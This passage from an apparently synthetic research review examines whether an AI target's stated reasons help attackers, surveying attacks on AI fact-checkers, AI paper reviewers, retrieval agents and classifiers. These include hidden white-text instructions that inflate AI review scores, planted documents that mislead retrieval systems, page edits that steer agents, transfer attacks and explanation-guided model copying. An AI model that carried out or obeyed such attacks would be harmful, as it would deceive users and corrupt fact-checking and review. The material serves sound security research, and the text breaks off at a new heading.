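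Agreement from a second AI reviewer is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because two models may share the same biases. In the sample that Baumann and colleagues studied, the scores of two AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.15 between AI and human reviewers. The correlation between human reviewers was also low, at 0.14, so a convincing test would need several people to review each paper.

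*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI reviewer's scores and comments to revise a paper's presentation, with instructions to leave the experimental results alone. Human experts preferred the revised version 79% of the time. Editing for a higher score can therefore make a paper better for human readers, even if the research stays the same.

Revision is less effective against objections to the research idea. Vats and colleagues report that their system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons and unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 about novelty or importance. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), most of the human-written papers that still scored low after six rounds were about limitations or risks. Human reviewers had given these papers average scores of 4.5 to 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several. If an AI reviewer undervalues a whole type of research, authors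 may be unable to satisfy it without writing a different paper.

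## How much of the success comes from the reasons themselves?

An attacker who reads the target's reasons usually also gets more attempts, more computation or better instructions than the attacker in the comparison, so the reasons may not explain all of the success. For example, an author who answers an AI reviewer's comments also rewrites the paper several times, and the rewriting alone might raise the score.

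### When is an unreliable reason worth reading?

A toy model helps separate these effects. Suppose the target has eight possible objections to the claim that the lighthouse at Port Ellery is green, but only one of them decides the verdict. The attacker can answer one objection per attempt, and the verdict changes only when they answer the decisive one. An attacker who tries the objections in random order needs 4.5 attempts on average.

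Now the target also states a reason, which names the decisive objection with probability p. The attacker tries the named objection first. If the reason was right, that takes one attempt. If it was wrong, the attacker has wasted one attempt and has seven objections left, which take another four attempts on average. The expected number of attempts is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

| How often the reason names the decisive objection | Average attempts |
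|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| 70% of the time | 2.2 |
| 1 time in 8 (chance) | 4.5 |
| Never | 5 |

A reason is therefore useful if it is right more often than chance, even if it isn't fully faithful. Even a reason that is never right does little harm, since it adds only half an attempt. An attacker who knew that it was never right would rule out the named objection and need only four attempts.

Another model's predictions may be a better baseline than chance. Shown only the claim and the verdict, that model might correctly predict the decisive objection 60% of the time, and an attacker who followed its predictions would need 2.6 attempts. Using the target's stated reason would then take 2.3 fewer attempts than blind search, but only 0.4 fewer than using the other model's predictions.

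The measured benefit of the reasons also depends on the query budget. With four attempts, blind search succeeds in 50% of cases, and an attacker using the reason that is correct 70% of the time succeeds in 83%. With eight attempts, both always succeed. An experiment with a large budget could find no difference in success rates even though the reasons had halved the average number of attempts needed.

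### Do explanations reveal what drove the answer?

The 70% is invented, and the real figure depends on faithfulness, or how well a stated reason reflects what produced the verdict. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a reasoning trace as faithful if the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the trace. In an unfaithful trace, that information can go straight from the prompt to the answer, and the trace may fit the answer well without having produced it.

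Researchers cannot directly observe what caused a model's answer, so they change the prompt or the model's reasoning and look at the effect. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts, such as examples in which the correct option always appeared in the same position. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. Other early experiments cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), these tests suggested that reasoning traces may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. The same review cites 2026 work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on an answer.

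But a trace can also strongly affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models that normally included an expected item in more than 99% of their responses. Inserting a hint against that item into the reasoning trace lowered the share by 73 to 92 percentage points. The paper also found that the models don't acknowledge this influence. An attacker may therefore learn more from a trace than from a model's later account of it.

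Hint experiments can also be hard to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint, and notes that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint played no part in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint could influence the answer without appearing in the trace, through a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. Its method is to regenerate the reasoning from different points and see how the distribution of answers changes.

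An attacker doesn't need a complete account of the cause, only some idea of which change would produce a different verdict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test closer to that need. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. A separate predictor model then guessed how the first model would answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two details. It guessed once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Their measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

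NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for instance, the NSG would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles and five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Replacing the explanations with reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes cases.

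Some of the shortfall arises because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no explanation could predict. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could reach an estimated NSG of 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%, so randomness doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

Explanations also misled every predictor in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it avoids taking action when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

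An attacker who relied on that explanation would have tried to get around a principle that didn't govern the decision. On average, though, reading the explanations worked better than ignoring them, and the toy model requires only that. The NSG figures can't be used as values of p, because predicting a model's answer to a similar case is a different task from naming the one objection that matters.

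The researchers in these tests chose the possible causes in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead searched ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and ran experiments to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. It made the error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the names had caused most of the errors. They also studied reasoning models this way and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from a visible trace.

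Their method also shows what an attacker can do without reasons. An investigating model runs 5 to 15 such experiments per behaviour, and in the data used for evaluation each one took 30 responses. That makes 150 to 450 queries to the target, at an overall cost of $1 to $2. An attacker with unlimited queries could find the decisive feature by trial and error, without reading an explanation. Even an imperfect reason could be valuable to an attacker limited to ten queries, as in Bethany and colleagues' attacks on fact-checkers.

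### Could another model give the same reason?

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the explanation had to come from the model that gave the answer. They replaced it with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and measured the NSG again. The last column below shows how much of the original gain remained.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share of the gain that remained |
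|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations did better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and take this as evidence that a model has self-knowledge an outside observer lacks. For an attacker, the more important result may be that another model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Returning only a verdict would therefore have kept very little from an attacker in this setting.

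*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found an even smaller advantage when models predicted their own behaviour. A model's predictions matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (+0.27 compared with +0.25). The average of other models' self-predictions matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (+0.35 compared with +0.24), although averaging also removes some noise.

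The evidence from specially trained models is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. When both were trained on data about one of them, that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that, after training, models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, including more capable ones.

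*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reconciliation. A model may predict itself well without observing its own processing, because the predictor and the target share all their learned concepts. The paper also cites work showing that models are better at predicting models similar to them. If this explanation is right, an attacker would get the best guesses from a model similar to the target or, as in the main tests of Dynamic Deceptor, from the target model itself under different instructions.

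In these studies, the outside models saw everything the target saw, so the target's only possible advantage was self-knowledge. A fact-checker can have another advantage, because it also searches for evidence and its reason may report what it found. An outside model could guess that the lighthouse claim conflicts with some published source, but it couldn't know that the source was the harbour guide or that the guide came out this spring. An attacker might learn more from such details than from any insight the target has into its own judgement.

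Wu and colleagues' attack did much worse on health claims when the opposing evidence had to be guessed, which suggests that knowing the target's evidence helps when that evidence is hard to guess. A careful experiment would separate this benefit from the benefit of the target's reasoning.

### What explanations gave attackers of older classifiers

Attackers used explanations before language models wrote them in sentences. Older classifiers often came with numerical explanations of each decision. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the input's features. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have received a different decision.

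Such explanations can help an attacker choose the next query. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, describe such an attack on a loan model. If the lender says it refused an application because the income was no more than $5,000, the attacker submits the same application with an income of $5,001. The attacker also counts how often each feature appears in past explanations and changes the common ones first. Each answer helps locate the decision boundary, which separates the applications the model approves from those it refuses.

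With enough answers from the target, the attacker can train a surrogate model that copies it. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy models or recover private data. Counterfactual explanations are useful for copying because they lie just across the target's decision boundary. In one study, an attacker who received them used 1,000 queries to make a copy that agreed with the target about 93% of the time.

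Input gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input, reduced the number of queries the most. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after ten queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 queries that returned only labels. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, a single gradient reveals every weight.

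A written reason is unlikely to save that many queries. A gradient is an exact property of the model at one point, whereas a sentence about the harbour guide may be wrong and doesn't show how much the guide mattered.

The 25 studies don't include attacks that only try to change a verdict, such as *MISLEAD* (2024). *MISLEAD* used SHAP scores to choose which features to alter in tabular data and tuned the size of the change.

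These explanations could be wrong too. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) warns that the accuracy of LIME and SHAP varies with the type of model and the task. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), researchers deliberately built biased classifiers whose explanations hid the bias. On three datasets, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature first instead of the sensitive one in 84% to 100% of cases. An attacker who followed those explanations would have edited a feature that didn't affect the decisions.

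A perfectly faithful reason can also fail to help. Zhong and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation need only give one true reason for a decision. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a low income and also anyone without a job. An unemployed applicant with a low income is told only about the income, raises it, and is rejected again for being unemployed. In the toy model, p is how often the stated reason is the decisive one, so p may be lower than the reason's faithfulness would suggest.

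Oksuz and colleagues also define what an explanation adds to an attack:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Measuring how much the explanation e contributes to M, the success of attack A, requires keeping everything except e the same, including the target's ordinary output o, the attacker's prior knowledge K and the query budget Q. Many of the reviewed studies also changed the search method, the training procedure or the model used to copy the target, so their results don't isolate the explanation's effect.

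One study came closer to answering this question by training copies with and without explanations in a single design. The explanations improved accuracy by 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points on two simple image datasets and by 9.3 and 7.5 points on two harder ones. In a different attack, distorting the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. That attack may tolerate errors in the explanations, or it may have made little use of them.

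### Changing a decision without changing the facts

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, November 2026) seems at first to show that specific reasons matter a great deal. Wang, Chi and Jiang attacked Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 for use inside other software. Jev takes a case as input and returns only a probability, a choice from a list or a score.

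The attacker can add up to ten short comments to the case, each labelled as coming from outside. The comments may interpret the facts but may not add new ones, contradict the record, claim authority or say which answer to give. These limits keep the facts the same, so if Jev's original decision was correct, a different decision must be a mistake. In earlier attacks, the added text could make the new decision correct.

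The attack, called LEVER, gives a writing model four ways to argue, or "levers", adapted from argumentation theory:

- Evidence: reinterpret a fact that is already in the record.
- Inference: propose a reasoning step that leads from the same facts to another conclusion.
- Criterion: argue for a different reading of the question's test.
- Alternative: make a wrong answer look better supported than the correct one.

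For instance, if the record described a white lighthouse with a green lantern room, a comment using the criterion lever might argue that a lighthouse's colour means the colour around its lamp.

A separate model, which isn't given the correct answer, rejects comments that break the rules. The search then builds on the comments that move Jev's probabilities furthest towards a wrong decision. LEVER changed 75 of 216 correct decisions (34.7%) by a clear margin, using about 14 queries per success. A model not used in the attack confirmed that the comments in 65 of the 75 cases followed the rules.

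Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the attack on a subset of 59 cases. Three runs of the full method gave 21, 24 and 22 successes.

| Version | Successes out of 59 |
|---|---|
| Full method, first run | 21 |
| Writer gets no feedback from earlier attempts | 19 |
| Levers chosen at random | 21 |
| One generic instruction instead of the levers | 5 |
| No check for added facts | 30 |

Replacing the levers with a generic instruction cut the successes from 21 to 5. But none of the levers came from Jev's stated reasons, because Jev doesn't output any. The researchers wrote all four levers before the attack began and used the same four for every case. The drop therefore measures the value of good general advice about how to argue, not the value of reading a target's reasons.

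Part of the drop also comes from rule-breaking. With only a generic instruction, the writer tended to invent facts, and the checking model rejected every opening comment in 31 of the 59 cases. The levers helped partly by keeping the writer within the rules. But they also helped when the check ran only after the attack, producing 21 successes that followed the rules, compared with 7 for a search that asked the writer for plausible background.

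Removing the writer's feedback made little difference, since the result of 19 was only just below the range of the three full runs. That feedback consisted of Jev's numerical answers and examples of comments that had worked well or badly, and the search apparently still used the numbers to choose which comments to extend. The result is weak evidence about written reasons, which could have given the writer information missing from the numbers.

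The experiment shows a situation in which reasons might add little. Choosing levers at random worked as well as learning which ones succeeded. When the researchers removed the strongest lever, criterion, the attack still succeeded 15 times, compared with 20 on the same cases with all four levers. Many decisions apparently had more than one weak point. If addressing any one of three objections is enough in the toy model, which has eight, blind search takes only 2.25 attempts on average. A reason that identifies one of those three 70% of the time lowers the average to 1.6. That is a reduction of 0.65 attempts, compared with 2.3 when only one objection is decisive.

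LEVER also shows why a comparison should use the same attacking model throughout. Using a stronger attacking model raised the share of successes that followed the rules from 34% to 58%, a larger change than stated reasons have produced in most experiments that tested them.

### What a fair comparison would need

To isolate the effect of reasons, an experimenter could run the same attack in four versions. After each failure, the attacker would receive one of the following:

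- The true reason, which the target gave for rejecting this input.
- No reason, only the verdict.
- A shuffled reason, which the target gave for rejecting a different input.
- Another model's reason, written by a model that saw the input and the verdict but not the target's explanation.

A shuffled reason has the style and length of a real one but the wrong content. It should come from a similar input that received the same verdict, because an objection about gardening law would be obviously out of place in an attack on a claim about lighthouses. If shuffled reasons work as well as real ones, the attacker is benefiting from a prompt to think again rather than from the content of the target's reasons.

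| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| True reason and no reason | The total benefit of reading the target's reasons |
| Shuffled reason and no reason | The benefit of receiving any criticism at all |
| True reason and shuffled reason | The benefit of criticism that fits this input |
| Another model's reason and no reason | The benefit of a guess |
| True reason and another model's reason | The benefit that only the target can provide |

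For fact-checkers, a fifth version could give the attacker the list of documents the target retrieved, without any explanation. That would show how much of a reason's value comes from revealing the evidence.

The target should write a reason in every version, and the experimenter should withhold it where necessary. Asking a model to explain itself can change its verdict, so if the target explains itself in only one version, that alone may make it easier or harder to fool there.

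Each version also needs the same number of rounds, because an extra round can itself affect the result. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested moderation models that reconsider a verdict after a human reviewer objects, using invented objections. After one false objection, some runs continued with a second, different objection and others with a neutral request to reassess. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 18% on average after the second objection, but it also fell by 9% to 14% after the neutral request. The extra round doesn't fully explain the drop after the neutral request, because the first false objection was still in the conversation. But without the neutral request as a control, Lu and colleagues might have attributed the whole 18% decline to the second objection.

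The same number of rounds can cost different amounts, as the difference in price between Dynamic and Static Deceptor shows. An experimenter could therefore compare the versions twice, once with equal queries and once with equal spending. The first comparison matters more to a platform with strict rate limits, and the second to one facing spammers who pay for every model call. The experimenter should also report success after each attempt, because the toy model shows that a large budget can hide a real difference.

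Finally, the experiment should count a success only if the text passes Cen and colleagues' check or a similar one. Otherwise, it could credit the reasons for successes achieved by telling the truth.

### Which of these comparisons exist

Several of the studies described here compare some of the four versions of an attack, but none compares all four, and none uses shuffled reasons.

| Study | What it compared | What is missing |
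|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (Fact2Fiction) | The full attack, and versions that ignored the justification in one step | A version that never used the justification |
| Song and colleagues (AdversarialCoT) | Three rounds of revision guided by the trace, and no revision | Three rounds without the trace |
| *From Insight to Exploit* (Deceptor) | A model's guesses at the reason, and the verdict with a similarity check | The target's own stated reasons, and equal cost |
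| CREO | Strategies changed with and without records of earlier attempts | The trace separated from the rest of the record |
| *Logic Hijacking of RAG* | An attack with and without questioning the target first | Guessed or shuffled answers to the questions |
| Wang and colleagues (LEVER) | Four fixed levers, and a generic instruction | Any stated reason from the target |
| Vats and colleagues (AppliedScientist) | Five rounds with fresh reviews, and five with a fixed instruction | An attack, and an independent scorer for both versions |
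| Mayne and colleagues | A model's own explanation, another model's, and none | An attack |

Among the attacks, CREO comes closest to isolating the effect of the target's reasoning, because it includes a version that changed the strategies without the records. But the records also contained the target's searches, the documents it had read and its answers, any of which could have helped as much as the reasoning did.

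AppliedScientist gives a clearer answer for honest revision, since fresh reviews helped more than a fixed instruction. The researchers also replaced the human reviews that guided the first round with a review from the AI reviewer that scored the papers. After five rounds, scores were nearly the same in both versions. Criticism from people who took no part in the scoring was apparently almost as good a starting point as the scorer's own. However, the AI reviewer guided the other four rounds in both versions, which could have evened out an early difference.

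The missing versions wouldn't be hard to add. In Fact2Fiction, the planner could receive a justification for a different claim, or one that another model had written for the same claim, with the rest of the attack unchanged. Sample size is a harder problem. If the true reason raised an attack's success rate from 40% to 45%, an experimenter would need about 1,500 texts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A rise from 40% to 50% would require just under 400 per version. Using the same texts in every version would usually reduce these numbers, but most of the attack experiments used between 100 and 500 texts, too few to detect gains as small as those from using a model's own explanation instead of another model's.

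## How do these attacks compare with transfer-based attacks?

In Mayne and colleagues' tests, another model's explanation helped about nine-tenths as much as the target's own. If the same held for attacks, an attacker could get most of the benefit of explanations without querying the target. Transfer-based attacks use no feedback from the target, and the attacker prepares them entirely on surrogate models.

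An attack can be both reason-guided and transfer-based, because "reason-guided" describes what the feedback contains and "transfer-based" describes where it comes from. AdversarialCoT uses the target's own reasoning trace. SEP-Attack uses only confidence scores from surrogate models. DECEIVE-AFC uses a surrogate's justifications, so it is both. In practice, an attacker often chooses between feedback from the target and feedback from a surrogate.

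### Why a text made for one model can fool another

Models learn from overlapping text, so they tend to rely on similar cues and make similar mistakes. For example, several fact-checking models might give too much weight to pages that call themselves official. An attacker who finds this weakness in a surrogate can plant an "official" page saying that the lighthouse at Port Ellery is green, and other fact-checking models may accept it too. But if the surrogate accepted the page only because of a quirk, such as a preference for the word "emerald", the page will probably fail against other models.

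Using several surrogates reduces this risk, because a change that misleads four models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. *SEP-Attack* applies this idea to classifiers that sort news by topic or label reviews as positive or negative. In the main tests, the researchers chose a target from five small, older models, including BERT, and used the other four as surrogates.

The attacker doesn't know which surrogate most resembles the target. The method therefore generates many random sets of weights for the surrogates and picks four sets that differ widely from one another. For each set, it measures the surrogates' combined confidence in the correct label y of a text X:

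δ(X) = Σₙ wₙ · [Mₙ(X, y) − max Mₙ(X, y′)]

Here wₙ is the weight of surrogate n, Mₙ(X, y) is the probability that surrogate gives to the correct label, and the last term is the highest probability it gives to any wrong label y′. If two surrogates have weights of 0.5 each and margins of 0.6 and −0.2, δ is 0.2. The attacker wants to minimize δ.

Like TextFooler, the method finds the most important words and replaces them with synonyms, in this case ones that lower δ. It first changes more of the text than the rules allow, then undoes the least useful changes. This helps because a word's importance can change when the words around it do. Running the method ten times with each of the four sets of weights produces 40 candidate texts.

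To choose among the candidates, the method replaces some of the changed words with close synonyms and checks whether δ stays low, because a candidate that works only with one exact wording probably won't work on a different model. The method then sends the ten best candidates to the target, and the attack succeeds if any of them changes the verdict.

The table compares these results on BERT with the best result from six attacks that queried the target up to 100 times per text. Those attacks used the target's scores or labels, and none used stated reasons.

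| Texts | SEP-Attack, 10 tries | Best query-based attack, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| News topics | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 45.9% |
| Long film reviews | 99.1% | 45.4% |

In tests on 100 Yelp reviews, the attack also changed 64% of verdicts from a commercial Alibaba service and 75% from a Google one. Against three language models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews but only 32% to 42% of news items. All three models are now old, and the surrogates were much smaller than any of them.

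The steps designed to help with transfer added little. On news texts, success fell from 58.8% to 57.3% when the weights were chosen at random, and to 58.4% without the final selection step. An earlier attack that also used several surrogates and ten tries succeeded on only 12.7% of the same texts. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better search for words to change.

### What each approach requires

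An attacker who reads the target's reasons has to query the target, while one who uses surrogate models mainly needs computation to run them.

| | Attack guided by the target's reasons | Transfer-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | One per claim for Fact2Fiction; up to three rounds, plus initial questions, for AdversarialCoT | None during preparation; up to ten finished versions for SEP-Attack |
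| Access needed | A target that shows its reasons or reasoning trace | Surrogates that the attacker can query freely, sometimes with their scores |
| Cost per input | Model calls in every round, repeated for each new target | Possibly many attempts on surrogates; $0.40 to $0.70 per claim for ADMIT |
| Reuse across targets | Possible, usually with some loss | Intended from the start, but success varies by target |
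| Exposure to detection | The operator may see a series of similar inputs | The operator sees only the finished input or inputs |
| Dependence on the target's explanations | High | None |

*SEP-Attack* reports running times of about 21 seconds for news and four minutes for Yelp reviews, apparently per text. These times can't be compared directly with the prices of attacks that use paid calls to commercial language models.

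### When a tuned text meets another model

Song and colleagues used AdversarialCoT to revise documents based on one model's reasoning traces, then tested those documents on other models. The success rate fell in most pairings, though the documents kept some of their effect. The search step doesn't depend on which model reads the results, so the drop must have come from weaker persuasion. A document written to answer one model's objections and imitate its reasoning style is apparently less convincing to another.

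*From Insight to Exploit* reports much higher transfer rates, but the researchers showed the second classifier only those Dynamic Deceptor rewrites that had already fooled the original target. For rewrites made against GPT-4o, the last column of the table gives the product of the two success rates, an estimate of how often a text fooled both models.

| Texts | Fooled GPT-4o | Of those, fooled the second classifier | Fooled both, estimated |
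|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 86.3% | 44% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 99.3% | 47% |
| Hateful tweets | 96.8% | 100% | 97% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 68.5% | 51% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 72.0% | 47% |

Some rewrites that failed on GPT-4o might have fooled the second classifier, so its error rate on all the texts could be higher than the last column suggests. Among the rewrites that fooled Llama-3-70B, 82% to 100% also fooled the second classifiers.

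These second classifiers were specialised models, including a BERT-based toxicity detector, so the test doesn't show how well the rewrites would transfer to another large language model. They also made mistakes without any attack, and the spam classifier recognised only about 90% of unaltered messages.

The transfer rate on hateful tweets may also have been 100% simply because many of the rewrites had lost their offensive language, so the second classifier could have been right to accept them.

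### Six models tested against one another

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller comparison. Its attack, DEJA, plants one document that makes a question-answering system give a fluent but useless answer, such as that accounts of the lighthouse's colour differ. The attacker tries several versions of the document on a model, and GPT-4.1 mini scores how useful each answer is. DEJA then edits and combines the versions whose answers came closest to the desired vagueness. The feedback comes from the model's answers, not from reasons it gives for rejecting the document.

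The researchers tuned documents on each of six models and tested them on all six without further changes. Each row of the table shows the model used for tuning, and each column shows the model that answered.

| Tuned on | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 87% | 92% | 67% | 71% | 47% |
| Llama-2-13B | 90% | 100% | 89% | 65% | 73% | 49% |
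| Mistral-7B | 91% | 89% | 96% | 65% | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87% | 84% | 81% | 76% | 62% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 81% | 82% | 45% | 94% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87% | 87% | 85% | 69% | 74% | 58% |

Every model was most vulnerable to documents tuned on itself. The average success rate was 87% when the tuning model was also the target and 73% when it was not. The gap ranged from about 9 percentage points on Llama-2-7B to 23 on Gemini. Each row appears to use only 60 to 95 questions, so small differences between cells mean little.

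Success depended more on which model was attacked than on which model gave the feedback. Documents tuned on other models succeeded 88% of the time on Llama-2-7B but 45% of the time on Claude. Documents tuned on Claude worked better on all five other models than on Claude.

Much of DEJA's success doesn't depend on tuning. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, documents written in one pass, without repeated attempts to improve them, succeeded about 73% of the time. The full attack reached 81% with one search system and 85% with another. Most of the success seems to come from the general idea of inventing conflicting sources, which can transfer more easily than a reply to one model's particular objection.

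### Changing the agent but not the model

A target can differ from a surrogate even when both run on the same language model. In *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that answer questions by looking up a chain of facts. For example, to find where the builder of the Port Ellery lighthouse was born, an agent must first identify the builder. An attacker could edit the lighthouse's page to put its painter first and in bold, so that the agent looks up the wrong person. Any sentences the edits add must be true.

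The attacker has up to six rounds to find edits that work on an agent running GPT-5.1. The agent uses a design called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching. After each round, the attacker sees only which page the agent looks up next or what it answers. The researchers then gave the edited pages, unchanged, to 14 other combinations of model and agent design. The designs included Reflexion, which adds a step in which the agent criticises its own work, and tool-calling agents, which search through structured commands.

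| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | Tool-calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.3% (used for tuning) | 61.7% | 59.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 51.8% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.2% | 49.6% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.0% | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.5% | 58.7% | 68.3% |

Unlike the Deceptor test, this one includes pages that failed on the original agent. The average across the 14 other combinations was 58%, about 25 points below the original result. Keeping GPT-5.1 and changing only the agent's design lowered the result by 22 to 24 points, about as much as keeping the design and switching the model to Qwen or DeepSeek. So an attacker who correctly guesses which model a product uses may still have a poor copy of the product.

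These figures count any wrong step the agent takes after seeing an edited page. On the original agent, 63.2% of attacks produced a wrong final answer, and 52.1% sent the agent to the wrong page the attacker had chosen.

### Did the tuning transfer, or only the starting text?

A tuned text may work on another model for reasons unrelated to the tuning. *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. The researchers hid instructions in white text in 100 conference papers to influence AI reviewers. An attacking model revised each instruction for up to three rounds to raise a simulated reviewer's score, and the researchers then tried the best instructions on other reviewers.

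They also measured the effect of the instruction that the revision started from. The table combines both sets of results, given as average gains on a ten-point scale.

| Instruction tuned on | Gemini 2.5 Pro as reviewer | DeepSeek-V3 as reviewer | GPT-5 as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (starting text) | +1.91 | +2.80 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.97 | +2.78 | +1.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.79 | +2.94 | +0.15 |
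| GPT-5 | +2.09 (printed as +2.19) | +2.72 | +2.23 |

The instructions tuned on DeepSeek were slightly less effective on the other two reviewers than the starting text. Tuning on one model clearly improved the attack on another in only one case. The instructions tuned on Gemini raised GPT-5's scores by 1.04 points, compared with 0.20 for the starting text. DeepSeek's scores had little room to rise further because the starting text had already brought their average to 9.86.

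Zhou, Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to style. Tuning on DeepSeek produced short, blunt commands, which GPT-5 largely ignored. Tuning on Gemini more often produced role-play, which is harder to recognise as an attack.

It is unclear whether the reviewers' criticisms guided the revisions. According to the paper, the attacking model received the full review, but the published revision instructions contain only the previous text and its score.

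### Reading a surrogate's reasons

An attack can use written criticism throughout without ever querying its target. In *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker rewrites a real document to support a false claim, without knowing what questions users will ask. A language model generates likely questions from six kinds of user, such as a novice, a critic and an expert. MIRAGE incorporates some of these questions into the text to help the search step find it.

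A surrogate search system then measures how well each draft matches the questions. A surrogate language model answers a question after reading both the true document and the false one, and a judge assesses whether the answer followed the false claim and why. Another model compares the best and worst drafts, explains the difference and writes instructions for improvement. The loop runs for up to 20 rounds, with six new drafts in each.

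In the main tests, the surrogate and judge were gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the target ran on GPT-4o mini. The published success rates cover only cases where the search fetched the false document, so the last column multiplies each one by the rate at which that happened.

| Questions | Document fetched | Target misled when fetched | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% |
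| Financial | 99.7% | 95.8% | 96% |
| Recent events | 100% | 74.8% | 75% |

Feedback from the surrogate contributed to these results. When the loop on biomedical questions used only the search system's score, overall success was 49%. Adding the surrogate's answers and the judge's comments raised it to 59%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the judge's reasons from that of its verdicts, so the reasons alone may have added less than ten percentage points.

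Chen, He and colleagues also varied the surrogate models. Documents tuned with gpt-oss-120b misled Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.9% of the time when the search retrieved them. But when one document had to distort many facts at once, MIRAGE's overall success rate fell to 16–19% on the three question sets.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

These studies count different events as success. A changed label, a vague answer, a wrong search and a higher review score differ in how hard they are to produce and how much harm they do. The targets also range from BERT to GPT-5.1.

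The number of tries also affects the success rate. If each of SEP-Attack's ten versions had an independent 11% chance of working, at least one would work about 69% of the time. The versions resemble one another, so a single version's success rate is probably higher than 11%. Still, the 70.2% success rate on short film reviews is not comparable with a result from one planted document.

Feedback from the target can inflate the original success rate. In the salience study, the attack had up to six tries against the original agent and one against each other agent. Some of the original successes may also have been luck, as in Caville and colleagues' study. Part of the drop in success when a text moves to a new model could therefore also appear if the attacker reran the text on the original one. The salience study reduced this problem by turning off random variation in the agents' answers.

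*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 97.5% success rate against web-browsing agents for an attacking model trained on feedback from the target. This feedback recorded whether each attempt had worked and did not include stated reasons.

### Starting on a surrogate and finishing on the target

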